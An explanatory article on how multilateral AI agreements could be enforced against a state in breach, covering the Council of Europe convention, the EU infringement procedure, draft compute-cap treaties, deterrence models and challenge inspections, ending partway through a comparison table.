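# Enforcing multilateral AI agreements against a member state in breach

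## AI agreements, breaches, and what existing treaties can do

A multilateral AI agreement is a treaty that sets common rules for how several states, and the companies and laboratories on their territory, build and use artificial intelligence. A state that has accepted the treaty as binding is a Party to it. Some rules cover use, such as a ban on certain kinds of surveillance. Others, which so far exist only in drafts, would limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build.

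No police force has authority over states, so when a party breaches an agreement, any response has to come from the other parties. They may inspect, declare a breach, suspend benefits, impose joint sanctions, disable hardware or, at the extreme, resort to sabotage or force. As of late 2026, no AI agreement between states provides for all of these measures, and the main AI treaty that governments have signed provides for almost none of them. The evidence on enforcement therefore comes mostly from arms control, trade law and collective security, and from a few attempts to draft a complete AI treaty.

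### Verification, enforcement and three ways to break the rules

Verification means finding out whether Parties keep the rules. Enforcement is what the other Parties do when they find, or credibly suspect, that one has broken them. Either can fail while the other works. Inspectors may prove a violation that nobody punishes, and severe penalties are useless if nobody can establish the facts that would trigger them.

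*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft so far, and it treats covert and open violations separately. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) here means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards ASI until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They concede that their methods for catching covert violations would not stop a state that violates openly. Against open violations, the coalition would rely on export controls and enforcement.

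A breach can take several forms, and the evidence differs for each. The drafters worry most about a government's own secret project, such as a military laboratory training a forbidden system in an undeclared data centre. Proof is hard to get because the government controls access to the site, but once the site is discovered, there is little doubt about who is responsible.

A government can also breach a treaty by failing to police its companies, since the treaty binds them only through the government. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that each Party prohibit civilian and military development above a fixed compute limit. If a company trains a larger system, its government is in breach if it never passed the necessary law, or passed it and ignored violations. Outsiders can struggle for a long time to tell a weak regulator from a complicit one,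 and help would be a sensible response to the first but useless against the second.

The last form is refusal of inspection. A refusal is immediately obvious to everyone but hard to interpret, because the government may be hiding a training run or protecting military secrets unrelated to AI. Whether refusal counts as a breach depends on the drafting. In Miotti's text, the Parties only recognise the need for a protocol on independent evaluators and promise to negotiate one in good faith, so a government that turned evaluators away before that protocol existed would not be in breach. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lists challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site at another Party's request) among its tools.

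### What an inspector would count

A rule against dangerous AI needs a measurable limit, and both drafts base theirs on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which is a rough measure of the size of the training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, which they call the Strict Threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval and monitoring from the coalition. Below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, anyone could train without approval. The ban would immediately prohibit training runs as large as some already completed. By the estimates they cite, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They describe models of this size as near the 2025 frontier and the Strict Threshold as only slightly below them.

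Nobody outside a building can observe how much computation happens inside it, so the draft also limits hardware. It prohibits concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

An H100 performs around 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might get half of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 in a little over two days. Passing that threshold would not necessarily produce superintelligence, and the drafters say nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. Still, the number of chips a violator already has largely determines its breakout time, the time it needs from starting a breach to obtaining what the agreement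 forbids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but their draft lets the chips keep running permitted AI systems and accepts the shorter warning time.

Fixed limits also become less effective over time. The drafters use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. To restrict capability to the same degree, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to two after another. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods as well as training itself. Research is harder to monitor than a data centre, so the drafters rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and on the small number of people able to do such research, probably thousands or tens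 of thousands.

### The Council of Europe convention

None of this machinery exists yet. The nearest thing to a worldwide AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law. The convention contains no FLOP threshold or limit on chips.

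The convention is also not in force, although some websites report that it is. A copy of the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page from 23 October 2026 shows 21 signatories and one ratification. The European Union ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). A Council of Europe leaflet gives the same count under the words "A global framework in place", which overstate the convention's status. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards the three. If four more signatories had ratified in mid-November 2026, three of them Council members, the convention would have taken effect on 1 March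 2027.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed but not ratified. China has not signed. It took no part in the drafting, so it could join only after entry into force, and only if the existing Parties unanimously consented to invite it.

If the convention were in force and a Party broke it, the other Parties would first hear of the breach, if at all, from the Party that committed it. Each Party must report on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives, decides the format of these reports. The convention provides for no inspectors to check them on the ground. It requires each Party to set up independent domestic oversight bodies with adequate powers and expertise, but those bodies monitor their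 own country and are subject to its law.

The Conference has a consultative role in disputes. It may discuss the problem, make recommendations and help the Parties towards a friendly settlement. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the official commentary on the text, says the recommendations are not legally binding, though Parties should take them into account in good faith. If negotiation fails, the Parties to the dispute may use any other peaceful means they choose, but they must agree on the procedure, so an accused government can block any procedure by refusing to agree to it.

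One clause, Article 23(8), resembles a penalty. It allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a Party that has ceased to belong to the Council of Europe because of a serious violation of Article 3 of the Council's Statute, its basic commitment to human rights and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body of foreign ministers, can trigger a similar restriction on a non-member by breaking off relations with it on comparable grounds. Both routes depend on a state's general record, so a breach of the AI convention alone would not trigger the clause.

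The exemptions matter even more than the weak follow-up. A Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover matters of national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. A secret military training run would therefore probably not breach the convention. Each Party declares how it will deal with companies. Norway has undertaken to apply the convention's principles to private actors directly, Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", and the EU points to its AI Act. If a government had chosen loosely worded measures, it would be hard to prove that it had failed to carry them out.

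It would be unfair to blame the drafters for this, since they wrote a framework for human-rights law and expected further instruments to supplement it. Conventions of that kind usually depend on national courts and embarrassment, which can work on a government that has independent judges and cares about its reputation but would do little about a hidden data centre.

### The European Union's infringement procedure

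The European Union is the only group of states that can take a member to court over AI rules and seek financial penalties. Its AI Act is a regulation, so it binds all 27 member states directly. Articles 258 to 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union set out the procedure for dealing with a state that breaches EU law, which predates the Act and applies to EU law generally.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, begins with a letter of formal notice, which the government normally has two months to answer. If the answer does not satisfy the Commission, it may issue a reasoned opinion, a formal statement of the breach and the deadline for ending it. After that it can refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU under Article 258. Article 259 lets one member state bring another to the Court after first taking the matter to the Commission. A judgment against the state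 obliges it to comply but carries no fine. If the state still fails to comply, the Commission can return to the Court under Article 260 and ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty, or both. In June 2024, in Case C-123/22, the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for not carrying out an earlier judgment on asylum.

Article 260 also allows a fine at the first judgment, but only when a state has not notified the national laws needed to carry out a directive. The AI Act is a regulation, so a government that neglects it would normally face two rounds in court before paying a fine.

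The clearest breach of the Act so far is the failure of many member states to formally appoint the authorities that enforce it. Every state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025, including a market surveillance authority that supervises AI products and serves as the country's contact point. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted contact points for eight of the 27 states on the Commission's public list by March 2026. In November 2026, sixteen states had still not properly made their appointments, according to a Politico report relayed in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and the other ten had made provisional choices that still lacked formal approval.

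This is the most basic form of failure to police companies, because the authorities that would do the policing do not yet exist. The European Commission warns on its page *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against a state that misses the deadline. Fifteen months after the deadline, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was still writing to ask the Commission to start one.

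The Commission has moved faster over similar lapses. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, required each state to have a national coordinator from 17 February 2024. About nine weeks later, on 24 April, the Commission sent formal notices to Estonia, Poland, Slovakia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Portugal, Agence Europe reported. It also wrote to 18 states, including France and Germany, about missing authorities under the Data Governance Act, according to Agence Europe. The number of offenders does not seem to be an obstacle either. In one batch of cases, the Commission sent letters to all 27 governments over a single directive on industrial pollution, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*.

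It is less clear why the Commission has held back over the AI Act. In September 2025, 31 digital-rights organisations argued that its slowness was adding to governments' hesitation, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. They may be right, but governments had another reason to wait. Companies and politicians were pressing for a pause in the Act's timetable, and the responsible Commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said in June that she would not rule out postponing parts of it. A ministry that expects the rules to change has little incentive to hurry, even if the Commission sends it a letter.

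Hungary is the harder case because the state itself may be using forbidden AI. According to eucrim's *Hungary*, a March 2025 law lets the authorities ban events such as Pride marches, fine attendees up to €500, and use facial recognition on people suspected of petty offences, including attending a banned march. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the Parliament, told Euronews (2025) that Hungary was "the first big test" and that its plan was illegal because the Act allows biometric identification of protesters only in connection with serious crimes.

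The Commission began to examine the plan. Its spokesperson said that legality would depend on whether the police identified people in real time or afterwards from recordings, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. The Hungarian police are the ones who know which of these their system does. Campaigners thought the answer was obvious, and before a banned Pride event in Pécs that October, the non-profit law centre ECNL's appeal *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* called for an infringement procedure. It warned that the new law would let the police identify even jaywalkers in real time.

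No such procedure under the AI Act appears to have followed. The Commission already had a case before the Court over the child-protection law on which the Pride ban rests, and it later opened a procedure over the treatment of journalists, described in *Infringement procedure against Hungary for failing to comply with EMFA and AVMSD* (Barki, 2026). A general reluctance to confront Hungary therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps the Commission preferred cases it could prove from the text of a national law, since the AI Act charge would have required evidence about how the police use their cameras.

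Even when the European Commission does act, enforcement can take years. Its June 2026 package of decisions included an Austrian case about public participation in environmental matters that had begun with a letter in July 2014. Most cases end sooner, and a slow penalty can still be useful when a state has failed to appoint a regulator. But a training run that takes days or weeks would be over before the two-month deadline for the state's first reply.

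The EU model also depends on two arrangements that other groups of states lack. Its members have agreed in advance that a court can judge them without their consent to each case, and the Commission can deduct unpaid fines from the money they receive from the common budget. The United States and China share no such court or budget.

### Talks between the United States and China, and at the United Nations

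After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. The Chinese statement a day later used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". As reported, the arrangement caps no training and admits no inspectors, so for now either side could breach little in it. A working incident channel could still matter later, because a government accused of cheating needs a way to explain itself quickly.

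In resolution 79/325 of August 2025, the UN General Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for exchanging views, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can order a state to do anything. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution that would impose obligations. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, but a briefing does not bind states.

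### What the draft treaties would do to a violator

Only proposals show what a stronger agreement might contain. In addition to those by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. This treaty would let large-scale development continue under supervision unless the risks proved unacceptable.

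| Draft | What it limits | How the others find out | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miotti | Bans systems above 10^24 FLOP; requires safeguards from 10^21 | States report their own large chip sites; an agency and outside evaluators await later talks | Consultation and negotiation; no penalty named |
| Scher and colleagues | Bans training above 10^24 FLOP; monitors it from 10^22; restricts research | Chip tracking, monitored facilities, challenge inspections, national intelligence | Diplomacy and sanctions, then disruption of the project |
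| Scholefield, Martin and Barten | Requires strict oversight above a compute threshold | Audits of models, security and company governance, under a network of AI safety institutes | The network may order a pause in development |

Miotti's treaty is stricter about what states must prohibit than about what happens if they fail to do so. Each Party must prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for stopping a dangerous training run on its own territory, and must report to the Security Council any "individual or group" that it suspects of building a highly dangerous system. Both duties suit cases where governments are willing to comply and the danger comes from a rogue company. Against an unwilling government, the Parties have annual conferences and a promise to negotiate an agency whose main purpose would be enforcement, but the text does not specify that agency's powers.

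The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a similar gap, though at a later stage. Its network of institutes would have the authority to order a pause, a real power that neither the Council of Europe nor the UN has anything like for AI. However, the order applies to a development project, and if the government owns the project or decides to shield it, somebody still has to make the government comply.

The MIRI draft goes furthest because Scher and colleagues assume from the start that some state will cheat. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then move to other means "to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI development". The most severe measures, called Protective Actions, include sabotage, seizure and force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political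 will for such an agreement does not yet exist and that it is hard to predict how well the enforcement measures would work.

Miotti in 2023 and Scher and colleagues in 2025 both set the threshold for an outright ban at 10^24 FLOP. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, matching the result of a 2025 run of that size would have taken about nine times as many operations in 2023. Both texts allow for revision, and Miotti's requires the Parties to review the ban threshold at least once a year. A Party under investigation would have a stake in the outcome of that review.

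## When a threatened penalty deters a state

Scholars have disagreed since at least the 1980s about whether treaties need penalties. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019), a survey of agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, describes two kinds of explanation for why states comply with treaties. On the rational-actor view, a state complies only when doing so serves its direct interest, so a treaty needs sanctions. Normative explanations give more weight to long-term concerns such as reputation, a working international system and officials' own commitment to the rules. A drafter who accepts the normative explanations would put more effort into helping states comply than into threatening them.

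### Managing breaches or punishing them

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, made the best-known case against relying on penalties in *On compliance* (1993). They argued that governments very often break treaties without having calculated that they would benefit. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may change in ways it cannot control. A fine removes none of these causes. Chayes and Chayes preferred to settle disputes through discussion, give technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct visible to the others. They also thought that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" overall level of compliance.

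Chayes and Chayes had some evidence that deliberate defiance is rare. They cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane identified only forty interesting cases where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but denied that this made penalties unnecessary. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The three compare such governments to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched from Mahler to easier music by Haydn. A high compliance rate is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how demanding the treaties were. The same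 doubt applies to Keohane's forty cases, since a government that avoids inconvenient commitments will rarely have to decide whether to honour one.

Their measure of difficulty is a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, the US-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, was shallow by this measure because it let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides were planning anyway. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much deeper, and governments cheated on it. It allowed the United States to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Unclear wording and a shortage of funds don't explain why these ships were too big.

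Downs and colleagues also reinterpret a case that the managerial school, their name for their opponents, regarded as evidence for its view. From 1954 to 1978, limits on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little effect. A new convention then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which reduced the cargo they could carry, and compliance became almost perfect. This was partly because tanks are easier to inspect than discharges. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine.

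In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) examined fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, while ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs measured the depth of each agreement by how much behaviour had changed since signature, and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the strength of enforcement. He calls this measure crude, and it also leaves open whether strong enforcement produced the depth or only accompanied it. Either explanation counts against the view that enforcement is irrelevant. Downs also points out that a low number of punishments proves nothing, because a government that makes an effective threat never has to carry it out.

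The link between depth and enforcement has exceptions. The treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads were deep but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues concede this, but suspect that the cuts seem deeper than they were because they are measured against the arsenal of a Soviet system that was disappearing.

For AI, the two schools mostly describe different agreements. The Council of Europe's convention mostly requires what its signatories were already inclined to do, so they may well comply without any threat. The MIRI draft's ban on large training runs would require far more, but most governments could not carry out such a run anyway, much as most members of the weapons treaties that Dunworth surveys never had a stockpile. A compliance rate averaged over a hundred Parties would therefore be almost useless for judging the two or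 three that matter.

Management would still be useful in many cases, such as when a ministry has failed to set up a regulator or when parties dispute whether two linked training runs count as one. Perfect compliance is also not always worth having. Chayes and Chayes recall that the whaling convention set its quotas too high, so the whale population crashed even though members fully complied. An AI treaty with a badly chosen compute threshold could fail in the same way.

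### The deterrence condition

Deliberate breaches are where the two schools really disagree, and a short inequality captures the choice that a government faces when it considers one. It needs five quantities:

- p, the probability that the coalition detects the breach if the state cheats;
- q, the probability that the coalition wrongly accuses the state if it complies;
- c, the probability that the coalition acts once it has made an accusation;
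- S, the cost of the penalty to the accused state;
- G, what the state gains by cheating, after the expense of hiding it.

A state that complies still runs some risk of punishment by mistake, and its expected loss is q × c × S. A state that cheats gains G and expects to lose p × c × S. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the second loss exceeds the first by G or more:

(p − q) × c × S ≥ G

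In an invented example, a coalition catches 70 per cent of breaches, wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest states, and acts on half its accusations. It can impose a penalty worth 20 to deter a breach worth 5. Cheating raises the state's expected penalty by (0.7 − 0.1) × 0.5 × 20 = 6, which is more than the breach is worth, so the state complies. If the state comes to doubt the coalition's resolve and puts the chance of action at 40 per cent, the increase is only 4.8 and the state cheats, even though the inspections and the penalty are unchanged. The threat stops deterring the state once it puts that chance below a threshold of just under 42 per cent.

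With c at 0.4, raising the penalty to 21 would restore deterrence. But harsher penalties usually cost more to impose, so raising S can lower c. If the coalition doubled the penalty to 40 and its members became less willing to impose it, so that c fell to 0.2, the result would again be 4.8.

False accusations weaken deterrence because they lead to honest states being punished too. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.3 in the first example, the left side falls from 6 to 4, because a state that expects to be punished either way has less reason to forgo the gain from a breach. When the evidence is noisy, Downs recommends that members require more of it before they punish and impose a larger penalty when they do. Suppose a stricter standard of proof lowers p from 0.7 to 0.6 and q from 0.1 to 0.02. With c at 0.5 and S at 20, the left side is 5.8, close to the original 6, while an honest state's expected loss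 falls from 1 to 0.2.

The expected loss from mistaken penalties affects whether states join at all, since governments can refuse. A state has reason to sign only if the benefits of membership exceed the burden of following the rules plus that expected loss. A coalition that tried to make up for poor inspections with enormous penalties could therefore deter honest states from joining.

A less respectable reason for governments to want weak penalties is that they may want to break the rules themselves. Downs suggests that trade ministers kept enforcement weak under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, because they expected to need to violate it in a bad recession. Negotiators of an AI treaty who wanted to keep a military option open would have a similar motive.

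When detection is perfect and action certain, the inequality reduces to S ≥ G. Downs and colleagues state this condition and emphasise that it has nothing to do with fairness. The penalty must at least equal the violator's gain, which may be much more or much less than the other Parties' losses, so responding in kind may not be enough.

In one model, two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, and each can punish cheating only by raising its own tariff again for a time. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the rewards of cooperation, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37 per cent, though the exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, including a discount rate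 of about 5 per cent per period. More generally, withdrawing a treaty's own benefits has a limited deterrent effect, so a demanding treaty may need penalties from outside it.

All five quantities are estimates made by the government that is considering cheating. If that government does not believe the coalition would act, c is low, even if the coalition certainly would. The inequality also assumes, as a simplification, that the government makes a single decision by comparing average gains and losses. How much sanctions have actually harmed their targets is a separate, empirical question.

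### Why members may leave the punishing to others

The value of c depends on governments, which must weigh their own losses from punishing the violator. A firm that stops selling to the violator loses revenue, and a state that joins in sanctions may face retaliation. Each member will punish only if it would lose less by doing so than from the further decay of the agreement if it stayed out. This gives members an incentive to free-ride by leaving the punishment to others.

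In another invented example, each of ten members would lose 10 from decay and 2 from punishing. If all ten punish, they lose 20 in total but avoid losing 100, so punishing is worthwhile for the group. But if one member's absence raises the chance of decay by only 10 percentage points, that member loses 2 by taking part and avoids an expected loss of only 1, so it stays out and hopes the other nine will act. If they all reason this way, c falls to zero and the inspectors' work is wasted. If there were only two members, and each lowered the chance of decay by 50 points by taking part, each would lose 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and both would act.

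Downs notes the same tendency in agreements on public goods such as clean air, where each member has less incentive to punish as membership grows. The other members also cannot stop a violator from breathing the air they have cleaned. Safety from a dangerous AI system is a public good. If the other Parties refrain from building superintelligence, the violator is safer too, and they can withdraw that benefit only by building superintelligence themselves, which would endanger them as well. Downs's answer is linkage, in which members withhold something valuable under a different agreement, such as a trade deal. An AI coalition would have to withhold things it can deny to a single state, such as chips, markets or access to its own AI systems.

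Downs and colleagues suggest that it may help to restrict a demanding agreement to states that are unlikely to break it often, though they admit they do not know whether demanding terms really conflict with wide membership. Automatic rules can also help, because governments do not have to decide each time whether to act. Under GATT, a losing party could veto the finding against it. The World Trade Organization reversed this rule, so findings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects.

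The tanker rules had a different advantage. A port could detain a ship without waiting for the others, and doing so hurt the owner a lot and the port only a little. An AI coalition has no exact equivalent of a port, but it can likewise compare how much any penalty would hurt the target with how much it would hurt the state that imposes it.

### Punishment and denial

The penalties discussed so far come after the breach, and the violator has to endure them. Such punishment works by making a breach unprofitable, whereas denial works by preventing the breach from succeeding. The distinction matters little when a state cheats on tariffs, because other states will be just as able to retaliate a year later, but it matters a great deal if the violator expects its project to leave them unable to retaliate.

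*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, capability would have to jump too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene, and the new system would have to undermine even the threat of nuclear retaliation. Other states could then no longer deter the winner, so anyone who wants to stop such a project has to act before it is finished.

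The deterrence condition changes if a violator that succeeds can no longer be punished. Let d be the probability that the coalition stops the project in time. If it does, the violator gains nothing and pays the penalty S. If it does not, the violator takes the prize G and escapes the penalty. Leaving false accusations aside, the state complies when d × S is at least (1 − d) × G. With the earlier invented values of S = 20 and G = 5, a 20 per cent chance of being stopped is enough. If the prize is worth 1,000 instead, the coalition needs a 98 per cent chance of stopping the project, and raising the penalty fivefold, to 100, lowers that only to 91 per cent. If the prize is unlimited, no finite penalty will deter the state unless it is sure that it would fail.

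Denial therefore requires the coalition to detect the project, agree on what it has found and act within the violator's breakout time. A large hidden cluster could pass the MIRI draft's training limit within days, so a coalition that began to deliberate only when the training run started would be taking a large risk. The coalition could try to delay or stop a project through export controls, remote shutdown of chips or sabotage.

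Ordinary penalties are still useful in the early stages. A state that buys undeclared chips or turns away inspectors has gained little so far, and the coalition can still hurt it. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips prohibits the preparation itself, when moderate penalties might still outweigh the gain. This helps only if the state believes that the coalition will respond to a minor offence, and a government determined to reach its final goal may accept the early penalties.

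It is uncertain whether any AI project would bring a decisive and lasting lead. If the lead were small or temporary, the violator would remain exposed to trade restrictions and retaliation, and the original inequality would apply again. But a state decides whether to cheat before anyone knows the answer, so the coalition has to deal with what the state expects.

### Whether a race defeats itself

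Katzke and Futerman think this reasoning exaggerates the temptation to cheat. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that advocates of a race rely on: that superintelligence would be decisive, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that if both hold, a race would be disastrous even for the leading state.

If a state tried to build superintelligence, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. If the state avoided war, it would have to control a system stronger than any army, and the speed of development would leave little time to learn how. If it kept control, the few people in charge would hold overwhelming power over their own country, which in the United States would probably mean the end of liberal democracy. A government that understood these risks would prefer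 that nobody, including itself, built superintelligence.

In the prisoner's dilemma of game theory, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice over superintelligence as a trust dilemma instead, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that both hold back get 10 each and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has the last pair the other way round from the usual convention, but only this reading fits their text.)

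Under these payoffs, a state that puts the probability of the other's restraint at r can expect 10r from holding back and 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, from racing. It should hold back whenever r is above one in nine, about 11 per cent. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement would need little enforcement, and that the prospect of war between the great powers "may be enforcement enough".

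The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If a government valued that at 9 instead of 2, it would hold back only if it thought the other side was more likely than not to do the same. At 12, it would race however much it trusted its rival, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. States act on the payoffs they perceive, and a confident government may expect a very high payoff from racing alone.

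*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, maintains that superintelligence would be fatal and that no country that understood this would break a ban on it. It concedes that a state might be reckless enough to try if it saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A government that weighed each outcome by its probability would accept those odds unless it considered extinction more than 19 times as bad as victory was good. The supplement argues that a coalition of frightened great powers could change such a state's incentives, by force if necessary.

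Katzke and Futerman assume, as their opponents do, that governments are rational and well informed, to show that the case for racing undermines itself. They do not claim to have shown that the assumption is true. Their argument is a strong reply to someone who advises a government to race, but it is weaker as a prediction of what governments will do.

Even a cautious state could end up racing. In one example, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. To change that decision, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. Inspections might do that by showing that China has no such project. A coalition that could reliably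 stop a project in time would also lower the chance, even if the United States did not trust China's intentions.

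## Inspecting a suspected site

Suppose a Party to the MIRI draft has put 10,000 undeclared H100 chips in a building on a military base and plans to train a forbidden system there. Before the other Parties can punish the breach or stop the project, they have to notice signs of it, agree that the site should be inspected, get inspectors inside and learn enough to act on.

### The first signs

The Party's own declarations will omit the suspected building, but gaps in a state's paperwork prove little because most are innocent. The best record of such gaps comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) reports that almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999. Many governments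 had underestimated the work or lacked the necessary laws and staff, and even the United States was late in declaring its chemical industry. The OPCW treated such lapses as deficiencies in implementation and avoided the word "non-compliance" because it would have caused political animosity.

Chips are easier to track than data centres because few companies can make them, while a covert data centre may be hard to spot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on the discovery of secret data centres. With servers and cooling, 10,000 H100s would draw very roughly 10 to 15 megawatts, which might not look odd at a large base or factory. A violator might also be able to split one large training run across several clusters of about 5,000 chips. If the coalition counted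 10,000 fewer chips than the manufacturers had shipped, it would know that chips were missing but not where they were.

Locating a suspected site would require national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools. The MIRI draft forbids Parties to interfere with each other's tools or deliberately conceal things from them, a rule borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Dunworth notes that these tools are expensive and governments can politicise the results. A handful of states would produce most of the evidence, and the others would have to decide whether to believe them.

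An employee could reveal more about a suspected site than a satellite could. The draft bans retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and requires Parties to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying them but warn that this might look like paying citizens to defect. Informants most need the ban on retaliation when their own government runs the secret project, but it is weakest then because that government has to obey it. Asylum is more useful to informants who can leave the country.

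If an engineer does get out with photographs of the racks, another Party could first ask the accused government for an explanation. The draft gives that government five days to answer, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But asking would also warn a violator, whose cluster could pass the draft's training limit well before the deadline. Neither text requires the accuser to ask first, and here it would have good reason to request an inspection immediately.

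### Who can stop an inspection

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. An annex to the convention, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the detailed timetable. The two systems differ most in the procedure for deciding whether an inspection takes place.

| | MIRI draft, Article X | Chemical Weapons Convention |
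| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | Needs approval by consensus of the Executive Council | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours |
| Inspectors | Both the inspected and the requesting Party must approve them | The Director-General picks them; nationals of the two states are excluded |
| Access | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Within 108 hours of the team's arrival at the point of entry |
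| Searches at the exit | People and vehicles | Vehicles, but not people or their private cars |
| Limit | 20 inspections a year in one Party's territory | 84 hours per inspection, unless the inspected state agrees to more |

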